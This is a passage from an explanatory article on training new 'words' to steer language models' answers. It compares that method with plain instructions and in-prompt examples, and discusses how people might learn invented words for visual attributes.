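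The researchers had defined nearly all these concepts in English to create the training examples. One concept, "likely", would be harder to demonstrate. It describes an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Including five examples in the request produced such answers 28% of the time, while using a new word produced them 67% of the time. People can define this concept in a sentence, but they have no ordinary way to recognize such an answer.

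#### Limits of new words

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with ordinary instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and an English instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 86% of the gap to the training examples, and the new word closed 69%. A new word may therefore add little when people already have words for something.

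Combining the words was also harder than the comparison with "houseboat" suggests. When Park and colleagues used both words together, the effect on suitability for children fell from 69% to 23%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got better results from words they trained together. For answers that had to be short, contain numbers and be "likely", their words scored 0.48 on a combined measure of success. When they put examples in the request instead, the score was 0.39.

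It is also debatable whether the new item is a word in the usual sense. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers by Hewitt's group, groups the method with fine-tuning and steering, two other ways of changing a model's behavior. Language models, like people, can learn ordinary new words from seeing them used. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) found that five models could define only 13–30% of the Korean words coined in the last year of the models' training data, but could infer a meaning from a single use. But such words describe things that people already understand, so learning them is easier than learning a concept that nobody can explain.

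None of these experiments tested new words for visual attributes. A user of the 2011 system could have typed an invented word for a split, since the program doesn't use the name's meaning. Other people would have to learn the word from pictures for it to help them. Laina and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, because workers could often recognize new members of a mixed cluster after seeing ten examples.

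People who had learned such a word could use it to describe images and to tell the system when it misapplied the word. They could also use it for zero-shot recognition if they knew the new category's appearance well enough to judge whether the word applied. But each word would take time to learn. At ten pictures per word, people would have to study 1,280 pictures to learn a 128-bit code, and they might still disagree about what a word covers, as Kovashka and Grauman's workers did about "open".
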